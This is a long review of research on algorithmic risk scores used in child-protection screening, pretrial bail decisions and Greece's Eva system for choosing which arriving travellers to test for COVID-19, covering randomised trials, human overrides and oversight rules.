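−Σ_i [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)] + λ Σ_j |β_j|,

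where y_i is 1 if the agency removed the child and 0 otherwise. The first part penalises bad predictions and the second penalises large weights. A higher λ pushes more of the weights to exactly zero, so the model drops facts that add little.

Workers see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the formula. Each score covers a twentieth of children, so a child who scores 20 is in the 5% with the highest predicted risk. The predicted chance of removal from home is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. In 76% of random pairs of a removed child and a child who stayed at home, the model gives the removed child the higher probability.

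The new allegation does not affect the score, which depends mainly on the household's past contact with child protection. A child with no such history may get a low score even if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, which state law requires to be investigated. Another child may score 20 because of a long history, even though the latest call describes nothing the law counts as abuse or neglect. Managers trained the teams with examples like these and left them free to disregard the score.

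### Fewer injuries without more investigations

The Colorado trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Software randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and was meant to keep that assignment if somebody reported the household again. When scores were available, teams recorded them in at least 73% of cases.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. This largely avoids the selective labels problem, because a hospital can treat an injured child whether or not anyone investigated the family. They counted only visits 30 days or more after assignment, because an investigation can itself lead to a medical examination.

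Access to the score reduced injury admissions by an estimated 21%, from about 166 to 132 per 1,000 children. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit, including visits for injuries and exposure to drugs, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had registered the six measures in advance but not a method of combining them. Other reasonable methods gave similar results, with p-values of up to 0.10. Some benefit seems likely, but its size is quite uncertain.

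The benefit appears larger among the children who suffered most. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, a drop of about 20 children. Grimon and Mills had not registered this test, so it deserves less weight. Still, the tool needs to achieve little to pay for itself. Building and running it cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills estimate that maltreatment costs the public at least $62,500 per child, so saving a quarter of that for 20 children would cover the tool's cost.

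When teams could see the scores, they did not investigate more families overall or, more surprisingly, more of the high-scoring children. With or without the tool, a child's score was almost unrelated to the chance of an investigation. This is partly because the law gives so much weight to the current allegation. Many high-scoring families were also already known to the agency, which had investigated 30% of the children with the top score within the past year.

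The teams seem to have improved by choosing different children from among those with similar scores. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available. Because the two groups were alike at the start, this suggests teams with the score left fewer endangered children without a visit. Investigators, who were not given the scores, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the teams had the score, compared with 6% when it was hidden.

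A score can improve decisions even when people don't follow it. Grimon and Mills suggest that this one did so by saving the teams some effort. Workers could already look up almost everything that went into the score, but the records were long and disorganised. If a child scores 18, the team knows at once that the family has a serious history and can spend its few minutes on whether something has changed, such as a parent starting to drink again.

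The teams' notes offer some support for this account. When the score was available, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from about 59% to 63%, and the share with words such as "new" or "prior" rose from 65% to 69%. The reduction in harm was also concentrated in cases where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But these changes in language are small, and a model that predicted from the notes' topics whether a team had access to the score did only slightly better than guessing. Any prompt to think about family history might have worked as well as the score.

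The effect on Black children was large but rests on few cases. Of the children in the trial, 170, or about 4%, were Black. When scores were hidden, teams were much more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. The gap was 43 percentage points in the main regression, although the paper's text gives 60. When teams could see the score, the gap almost vanished, and Grimon and Mills detected no increase in harm among the Black children concerned. Some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children. When Grimon and Mills used the full 1–20 score, as they had preregistered, the estimated change was about half as large and no longer statistically significant.

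### Would the score do better without people?

If a score predicts harm but workers barely follow it, an agency might consider letting the score decide which families to investigate. The trial could not test this directly because state law prohibits investigating families based on a score alone. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule under which the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated, using data from families whose scores the teams had not seen.

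Where the rule agreed with the team's actual decision, the researchers used the child's real hospital record. Where the team had investigated but the rule would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which is generous to the rule. The remaining children are those whom only the rule would have investigated. For them, the researchers had to assume a benefit R from the missing visit, and calculated harm as

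max(y_i − R, H),

where y_i is the harm that the hospitals recorded and H is the value for a child with no relevant hospital visits. The floor is necessary because an investigation can't prevent injuries that would not have happened anyway.

For any realistic R, children did better on average when people had the score than under the simulated rule. The difference was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that people with the tool do better than the tool alone. The case for people is strengthened by the assumption's generosity to the rule, which would probably have harmed some of the children it passed over. However, there are no data on R for children whom nobody visited.

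A second comparison needs less guesswork. Some agencies require an investigation above a certain score, so Grimon and Mills looked at children with the top score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate. When scores were hidden, later harm among these children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the scores, it was only 0.1 above, even though the teams investigated no larger a share of top-scoring children. A mandatory rule would therefore have added little once teams could see the scores. This result is also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.07 for the difference between the two groups.

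The simulation is most reliable about whom the rule would investigate, because this requires no assumption about the benefits of a visit. The rule would have investigated considerably more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

These results don't show that people would beat every algorithm. The developers left the current allegation out of the score, so the simulated rule doesn't include the most important fact in many cases. Software that also used the caller's account might do much better, and a trial of it would need its own comparison with people.

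A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives more direct evidence that people can add useful judgment to a risk score. The county has shown a similar score to hotline workers since 2016. For a time the software miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

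These workers did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, and presumably noticed when a score did not fit. This is encouraging, though an error in one family's data is easier to notice than an error in the model's basic design, which affects every score. Officials also do not always use overrides this well, as the evidence on judges in the next section shows.

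### A different result in Pennsylvania

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo ran the second trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026). Supervisors, who decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, saw a risk score alongside the usual records for a random share of referrals. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

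Northampton's supervisors used the score roughly as expected, doing more for high-scoring children, but the Colorado teams did not. This may be because they saw the score at different stages. Colorado's teams used it only to decide whether to investigate, a decision with strict legal limits. Supervisors deciding how closely to follow a case have more room to respond to a family's history. The trials also conflict less on foster care than they appear to. The Colorado trial found no significant effect on removals, but its confidence interval runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of almost a half.

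The two trials are harder to reconcile on what counts as success. Northampton's main evidence of benefit is the drop in later reports. In Colorado, such reports fell by only 5%. Reports by police fell by 12.5% and reports by school staff rose by 7.6%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills argue that reports are a noisy measure of children's welfare because they depend on who happens to be watching the family. A child in foster care also lives with different adults and meets different potential reporters. The drop in Northampton may well mean that children were safer, but hospital records would be more convincing evidence.

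The extra placements could also distort measures of the tool's accuracy. According to *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, an undated article by LehighValleyNews.com, the county's tool predicts placement outside the home within a year. If supervisors place more high-scoring children because of their scores, the predictions will look more accurate even though the model is no better at identifying danger. A model refitted to those records would then be trained partly on the effects of its own earlier scores.

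The same article describes a trial run in which supervisors used the tool to check reports that a first screener had rejected. This arrangement may have differed from the one in the experiment. If the score was between 1 and 8, the supervisor could drop the matter without reading the file, so for those families the software had replaced the supervisor's review. A screener's mistake about a family with little recorded history could easily go unnoticed.

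Two other studies are closer to the Colorado result, because officials in them rarely did more in response to a high score. Douglas County, Colorado, introduced a similar tool through a year-long randomised trial that began in February 2019, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman evaluated the tool and found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. But the pandemic disrupted the trial, and the design had teams use the score on some days and not others, so a family that came up twice could be in both groups. As a result, the trial had too little statistical power to detect effects on the children.

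*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of recorded team discussions from that trial. They covered 207 reports, only some of which came with a score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often explained that it gave too much weight to the past and missed the context. The researchers identified only two decisions that workers changed because of a high score. The transcripts could miss subtler effects, though, because a team that asks better questions after seeing a score has no reason to mention that the score prompted them.

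The other study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), compared a large western county's morning meetings, in which teams could see risk scores, with its afternoon meetings, in which a technical limitation prevented this. Across about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports but had no such effect on higher-risk ones. The effects were small and faded over time, so both trials might overstate what an agency would gain after several years, once the novelty has worn off.

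### Does the score predict harm or the agency?

These tools all predict whether an agency will remove a child, as a proxy for whether the child is in danger, so they partly predict the agency's own behaviour. Suppose two groups of families are equally dangerous, and the agency removes 20% of the children it investigates from each group. If it investigates 60% of the first group and 30% of the second, it will remove 12% of the first group's children and 6% of the second's. A model fitted to these records will rate the first group as twice as risky.

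There is good evidence that removal decisions contain this kind of distortion. *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) compared decisions by call screeners and investigators who were assigned to cases almost at random. An abstract of the same working paper under another title, *Racial Discrimination in Child Protection*, reports that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Leaving race out of the model, as the Colorado developers did, doesn't solve the problem if a family's record of past investigations reflects the same bias.

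The argument for predicting removal is that the other outcomes in an agency's files are worse targets. Allegheny's first tool also predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The county later dropped this target because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, according to its human services department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Anyone can report a family, but the county's revised model counts a removal only if a court ordered the placement. When the county checked scores against children's medical treatment for injuries, it found that the model of repeat reports added nothing to the model of removals (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019).

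Hospital records are a better test of the objection because they come from outside the agency. Grimon and Mills looked at the Colorado children whose scores the teams never saw, so the scores could not have influenced what happened to them. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. The pattern held within the main racial and ethnic groups, for boys and girls, and for richer and poorer families. There would be no obvious reason for this if the score predicted only the agency's habits.

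This refutes only the strongest version of the objection, because a score can rank children correctly within each group and still exaggerate the danger in one group compared with another. Low-income children in the trial suffered more harm on average, which justifies some difference in their scores. But when Grimon and Mills simulated decisions by score alone, the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income children did not reduce harm in those groups any more than the teams' own decisions had. Hospital visits are also an imperfect measure, because a family without a regular doctor may take a child with asthma to the emergency room, and the index would count that visit as possible neglect.

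The score's effect on racial disparities also depends on how biased officials are without it. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found that Allegheny's tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in both screening and removal. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool, so the assessment is not fully independent, but the result is consistent with Grimon and Mills's findings. A score fitted to biased decisions can still reduce bias if it is less biased than the officials who use it and they remain free to ignore it when it is wrong.

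## Risk scores and judges' decisions on release before trial

American judges can ignore the risk scores that courts give them before trial, and they often do. A 2018 simulation suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people. When courts showed judges simpler scores, the effects were modest. In the first randomised trial, the scores made no measurable difference to crime, missed court dates or time in jail.

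A judge usually decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will go free on a promise to return to court, go free after depositing money (cash bail), or stay in jail. The law generally lets the judge consider only the risk that the defendant will misbehave before trial, for example by missing a court date or committing another crime. A sentencing judge, by contrast, may consider what an offender deserves and what would deter others. Bail decisions are an unusually good test for algorithms because the judge and the software have to predict the same thing.

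### The gains that a simulation predicted

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City records to predict misbehaviour before trial. The model consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors of the earlier ones.

The researchers could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. They avoided much of this problem by comparing judges. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, but the lenient judges released more of them. The lenient judges' records therefore show how some of the defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed behaved after release.

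In a hypothetical example, two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 misbehave, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 misbehave. An analyst can use the algorithm to choose which 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to jail. If 45 of those 100 misbehaved, jailing all 100 would have left 800 people free and 135 − 45 = 90 cases of misbehaviour, compared with the strict judge's 112 for the same number of releases. The analyst can observe these outcomes because the lenient judge released all 900.

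This method can only test jailing more defendants than a lenient judge did. Even the most lenient judges jail some defendants, and the researchers had to simulate their outcomes under a range of assumptions about what the judges might have noticed. The algorithm also benefits from the lenient judge's decisions in this comparison, since the 100 people she jailed stay in jail.

In a simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. However, "crime" in the headline figures mostly means failure to appear in court, so a 24.7% fall would be less dramatic than it sounds.

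*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, describes mistakes the judges seem to have made. Judges released the defendants with the highest predicted risk almost as often as defendants with considerably lower risk. Strict judges jailed more defendants than lenient ones, but the additional defendants came from the whole range of predicted risk instead of the top. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, tending to release high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious.

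Part of the problem was noise, meaning that judges decided similar cases differently. Kleinberg and colleagues trained another model to imitate the judges' decisions instead of predicting misbehaviour, and it too reduced crime more than the judges did. A model that copies judges reproduces their systematic errors, but it removes the noise because it treats similar cases consistently.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges care about. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misbehaviour, according to Courthouse News. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that he found a clear improvement when an algorithm took over only the decisions in which such mistakes occurred. When it took over every decision, the result depended on how one weighs jailing people against misbehaviour. These findings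 support the claim that many judges predict badly more than they support replacing judges altogether.

In all these simulations, the algorithm's output is the decision. Real courts have given scores to judges as advice.

### Kentucky's mandate

In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consult a risk score and called for releasing low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal, explains that judges could override the recommendation if they gave a reason.

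Law professor Megan Stevenson published a study of the results in 2018. According to The Intercept (2020), the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the score became mandatory, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. By the start of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways".

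These figures compare the courts before and after the law, so other changes over the same five years could explain some of the rise or the decline. But the pattern fits inertia, since the law changed what judges had to read but left the same judges with the same power to set bail. Something similar seems to have happened in Virginia, where Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied a score used to recommend alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the score's influence on sentences declined over time.

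Judges setting bail in a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konečni seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation, although judges say they weigh many factors. If judges decide this way, a risk score would affect bail mainly by changing what the prosecutor recommends.

Self-interest may also have helped to restore the old pattern. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* describes judges who ignored the recommendations, and attributes this to the political pressure on judges who need to win or keep their seats. Voters are likely to hear about a man who kills someone after a judge releases him, but not about a man kept in jail who would have come back to court. Judges facing election therefore had the same reason to prefer cash bail after the law passed as before. Judges may also worry about their standing in other ways. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*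 (2025) examines how such concerns affect judges' use of scores before trial, and points out that a score can misrepresent risk and so undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use it.

Judges' freedom to override also produced unequal results, which the economist Alex Albright has studied. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* reports that once the law took effect, Kentucky's judges were less likely to release moderate-risk Black defendants than white defendants at the same risk level. If a score recommends release for 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants, and judges override it for 300 of the Black defendants and 200 of the white ones, 100 more Black defendants face bail despite the same recommendation. Such a gap does not prove that individual judges were biased, because moderate risk is a broad category and judges in some counties may override more often whatever the defendant's race.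 In either case, a common recommendation did not lead judges to treat defendants at the same risk level alike.

For some low-level arrests, Kentucky removed the judge's decision entirely and released people automatically, without bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the programme reduced the total time arrestees spent in detention by 43%. Failures to appear in court rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

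The programme suggests that an automatic rule can greatly change how often people are jailed, at least for minor cases. But it didn't achieve what the New York simulation had predicted, which was less jailing with no more misbehaviour. A rule that releases a whole category of people does not identify the few who are likely to miss court.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

The most rigorous evidence on the effect of showing risk scores to judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing there, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court that requires no deposit.

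The county uses the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system also used in dozens of other American jurisdictions. It uses nine factors covering the defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a flag for a raised risk of violent crime. Another formula combines these results with local policy and resources to recommend cash bail or a signature bond.

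From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, the commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) was the first analysis of the trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used slightly updated interim data on 1,891 cases to compare decisions made by the commissioner alone, by the commissioner with the score, and by the score alone. The table shows how often the commissioner's decisions matched the recommendation.

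| Recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing commissioners the recommendation raised their agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Commissioners who saw it agreed with it about 75% of the time, and those who had not seen it made the same decision in about 70% of cases. Seeing it made commissioners stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, so about a quarter of defendants faced cash bail whether or not the commissioner saw it.

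The recommendation may have mattered most when the commissioner was undecided. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the public defender for a signature bond. The commissioner thought it was "a close call" and followed the score's recommendation of a signature bond.

To find out whether decisions improved, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake. Courts can observe a signature bond for someone who then misbehaves. They can't observe cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it. Let Y(0) be 1 if a defendant would misbehave on a signature bond and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 if the commissioner sets cash bail. Because the trial chose hearings at random, the share of defendants with Y(0) = 0 should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. It follows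 that

P_shown(Y(0) = 0, D = 1) − P_hidden(Y(0) = 0, D = 1) = P_hidden(Y(0) = 0, D = 0) − P_shown(Y(0) = 0, D = 0).

The court's records contain everything needed to calculate how showing judges the score changes unnecessary cash bail. Suppose 600 of every 1,000 defendants receive a signature bond and behave well when the score is hidden, and 620 do when it is shown. Showing the score must then have reduced unnecessary cash bail by 20 defendants per 1,000, even though nobody knows how many others paid it unnecessarily.

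Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake, and their estimates were fairly precise. They also found no clear evidence that commissioners overrode the score correctly, either when it recommended cash bail or when it did not.

Following the score alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made. No group in the trial had its cases decided that way, so the researchers could calculate only a range for the score's performance. That range still showed that following the score would have meant requiring cash bail from substantially more people who would have behaved well, especially among non-white defendants.

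Some people might accept more unnecessary bail in return for less misbehaviour, so the researchers varied the weight on each mistake. When they measured missed court dates, the commissioner was clearly preferable if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly granting a signature bond. For new violent crime, the threshold was only 0.35. Below these values the results were inconclusive, and the score was not clearly preferable at any weight between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, a language model, also recommended too much cash bail when the researchers gave it the score's inputs. But Llama 3 is now old and saw only 12 facts about each defendant, so we can infer little from this result about newer systems that could read the whole file.

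Danser, Greiner and colleagues reported the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). High scores made commissioners somewhat stricter. Among defendants who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner could see the score, compared with 58% when it was hidden. Most of the difference was an increase in bail of $500 or less. But 28% of all defendants were involved in new criminal activity when the score was available, compared with 27% when it was not. The score also had no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

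### Why the predicted gains did not appear

Following the score more often would probably not have improved the commissioners' decisions in Dane County, because the score on its own was harsher than the commissioners and no more accurate. Kentucky's judges could at least have released more people by following the recommendations.

Danser and colleagues think the score may have been too weak a predictor. Defendants with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. This comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, so it might understate the score's accuracy if commissioners kept the most dangerous high scorers in jail. But other research also finds that such scores have limited accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial scores, including Dane County's, that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC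 is the chance that a score ranks a random defendant who misbehaves above a random one who does not, so random guessing would give 0.5.

The other explanation is that bail itself made little difference. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The rest would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided. If this is right, even a perfect score could have prevented misbehaviour by only about one defendant in twenty. Both explanations are tentative, as the researchers say.

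The second explanation would account for much of the difference from New York. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated a choice between release and jail, and a defendant in jail cannot flee to avoid court. In Dane County, a defendant with cash bail may pay it and go home, while one with a signature bond may stay in jail because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them. The trial tested a cruder prediction than the simulation did, and the decision it informed had less control over who stayed in jail. It shows that an agency cannot assume a gain from correcting judges' predictable mistakes, but it doesn't refute the claim that judges make them.

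Some evidence from other places is more favourable. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2014 along with other changes to its bail policy. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county released more defendants without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. This result applies to the reforms as a whole, and because the county already used another risk score, it is hard to say how much the new one contributed.

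Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk scores in criminal justice, which found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with the scores and the odds of reoffending 15% lower. If a court would incarcerate 30% of defendants without the scores, the first figure implies a fall to about 21%. This would be a substantial benefit, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and courts that adopt a score often adopt other reforms at the same time.

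Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would provide the scores for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before the trial's final report. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* acknowledges that the tool did not achieve the improvements people had hoped for, but still describes it as one that commissioners may use. Keeping the score is defensible because the trial found no harm, though a county can easily keep using such a tool out of habit.

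### Judges whose overrides help

The average effect of overrides may hide large differences between judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations, and compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at that judge's release rate. The release rates have to match because a judge who prefers to release more people will see more misbehaviour without being any worse at predicting it.

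For example, a judge might release 80% of defendants, and 12% of those released misbehave. If the algorithm had also released 80% and 15% of them would have misbehaved, her overrides reduced misbehaviour. If only 9% would have misbehaved, her overrides increased it. The researchers again used the random assignment of cases to deal with the unobserved outcomes.

Some judges did better than the algorithm and others did worse. To find out why, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang collected further details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, where the defendant lived and what a pretrial officer had recommended. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that these details helped a model predict the better judges' decisions but made it less accurate at predicting the worse judges' decisions. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or a charge of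 violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

The better judges therefore seem to have known which parts of the file mattered. This is a useful contribution, like that of the Allegheny hotline workers who noticed wrong scores. However, much of the information the judges used was already in writing, so a later algorithm could perhaps use it too. The evidence about what separates good judges from bad ones is suggestive at best, because it covers only 62 judges.

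Overrides can also reflect things that should not matter. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges' departures from the sentencing score correlated with age, marital status, employment and race. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer ones. Some of the leniency may be justified, since a sentencing judge has more to consider than risk, but the racial difference is much harder to justify.

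### Rules that require a human reviewer

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to review the output. Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) summarises the survey as finding that such oversight often fails to provide meaningful control, and that the reviewer may legitimise the algorithm's output instead of correcting it.

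Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override risk scores and show no sign of relying on them too much. The evidence from courts therefore gives little support to the common fear that busy officials will approve whatever the software recommends. But a judge who overrides recommendations at random is no more useful as a safeguard than one who always accepts them, and both comply with a rule that a human must decide. Kentucky required judges to explain only their overrides, so a judge who accepted a bad recommendation did not have to say why.

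Experiments with members of the public also suggest that reviewers add less than one might hope. In an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In one by Green and Chen, seeing an algorithm's predictions made participants more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm. Judges might do better because they have more experience and fuller files.

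The reply to Green is that some reviewers clearly add information. The better judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study did, and Dane County's commissioners avoided much unnecessary cash bail that following the score would have imposed. Removing human review from every decision would lose these benefits. It would make more sense to find out where review helps, which requires more than counting how often officials agree with the software. Dane County's 75% agreement rate would have been badly misleading without comparison to the hearings in which nobody saw the recommendation.

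An agency could hide the recommendation in a random share of cases, as Dane County did, and use the results to adjust who sees it and when. From the trial data, Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a rule that would show commissioners the score only for defendants with relatively high scores and a flag for violence. It would reduce the rate of mistakes by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the score. Letting only judges with good records override the recommendation might achieve more, if judges differ as much as they seem to. But each judge would need many cases before anyone could separate skill from luck, and a court would struggle to stop an independent judge from overriding the recommendation.

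## Virus testing at the Greek border in 2020

In the summer of 2020, Greece used software to choose which arriving travellers to test for the coronavirus. The system, called Eva, updated its estimates every day as results came back. In the peak season it found an estimated 85% more infected travellers than random testing would have with the same number of tests. Eva is a good test of whether software can help a government adapt faster, because the infection rate among visitors from Madrid could change within a week, while the risks in the earlier cases change over years.

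Greece reopened its borders on 1 July 2020 because its economy depended on summer tourism. Between 30,000 and 100,000 travellers arrived each day, according to WBUR's *Smarter health* (2022), but the country could test only about 7,500 of them. It could not expand testing capacity quickly, because new laboratory equipment took three to six months to arrive and the authorities had not yet approved rapid tests.

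Most European governments sorted countries into lists instead. Travellers from a "white" country could enter freely, those from a "grey" one needed a recent negative test, and those from a "red" one had to quarantine. Officials based the lists largely on published cases, deaths and test results, but Exemplars in Global Health's *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece* reports that infections typically rose nine days before the public data showed it. The lists were also inconsistent across governments. In July 2020 Croatia quarantined travellers from many of the countries whose residents Spain admitted freely.

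### How Eva chose whom to test

Each household had to fill in an online form at least 24 hours before arrival. The rule applied from 9 July, according to the Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Welcome to Greece!* Eva used the travellers' country and region of origin, age group and gender, and where and when they would enter Greece.

Eva then sorted travellers into groups with similar risk. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that the form allowed more than 500,000 combinations of traits, far too many to estimate a separate infection rate for each when only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected. Eva therefore started with one group per country and used LASSO, the method that simplified the Colorado child protection model, to find traits that predicted infection better than country alone. If the infection rate among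 travellers from Madrid differed enough from the rate for the rest of Spain, for example, Eva split Spain into "Madrid" and "not Madrid". Over the summer, Eva separated a handful of regions from their countries but never separated travellers by age or gender.

Next, Eva estimated each group's infection rate from the previous 14 days of tests. The formula was

r_k = (S·m + X_k) / (S + n_k),

where n_k is the number of recent tests in group k, X_k is the number of positive results, and m is the average rate across groups. The formula treats each group as if it had S extra tests with average results, and Eva calculated S from the data. Suppose m is 0.2% and S is 200. If one of 50 travellers from a small country tests positive, the raw rate is 2%, but the formula gives 0.56%. If 100 of 5,000 travellers from a large country test positive, the raw rate is also 2%, and the formula gives 1.93%. This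 correction mattered a great deal. The raw rates were so erratic that assuming nobody was infected would have produced smaller errors on average.

The designers avoided more complex models partly because officials needed to trust the estimates. They tested one such model on 67,154 recent records, using many small decision trees like the model in the New York bail simulation. When they added one invented positive case from one country, the estimate for a second country fell by 81% and that for a third rose by 504%.

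At midnight, Eva assigned the day's tests one at a time. Each test went to the group with the highest combination of estimated infection rate and uncertainty, provided that a port with tests left still had untested travellers from that group. Travellers received a code by email, and border staff scanned it to see whom to test. Laboratories returned results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used them to update its estimates.

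Test results took two days, so Eva could have wasted many tests on a group of travellers it had little data about before the first results came back. It avoided this by treating each pending test as if it had already returned the expected result. Bastani and colleagues reran the allocation for 1 September without this adjustment and found that Eva would have tested more than half of the travellers from a country with about 0.5 infections per 1,000, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.9.

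Eva replaced officials' judgment in choosing which travellers to test. For broader policy, it served as decision support. Officials saw its estimates on their dashboards and used them when deciding on travel rules and where to send mobile testing teams.

### Finding infections today or learning for tomorrow

Eva allocated some tests to groups that looked fairly safe, which some officials at first considered wasteful. A small example shows why this can be useful.

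Suppose an airport has ten tests a day for two days. Hundreds of recent tests show that 10% of travellers from country A are infected. Only five travellers from country B have been tested, all negative. Planners think B's infection rate is probably 2%, but they see a one-in-four chance that an outbreak has raised it to 30%. Their average estimate for B is 9%, so A looks like the better target. If they use all ten tests on A both days, they can expect to find two infected travellers in total.

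If they instead give three of the first day's tests to B, they can expect to find 0.97 infected travellers that day, only 0.03 fewer. There is a 21% chance that at least one of the three tests is positive. In that case, B's estimated rate rises to 24%, and the planners can expect to find 2.4 infected travellers by using all ten tests there the next day. Otherwise they return to A and can expect to find one. The second day's average is about 1.29, so the expected total for both days is 2.26.

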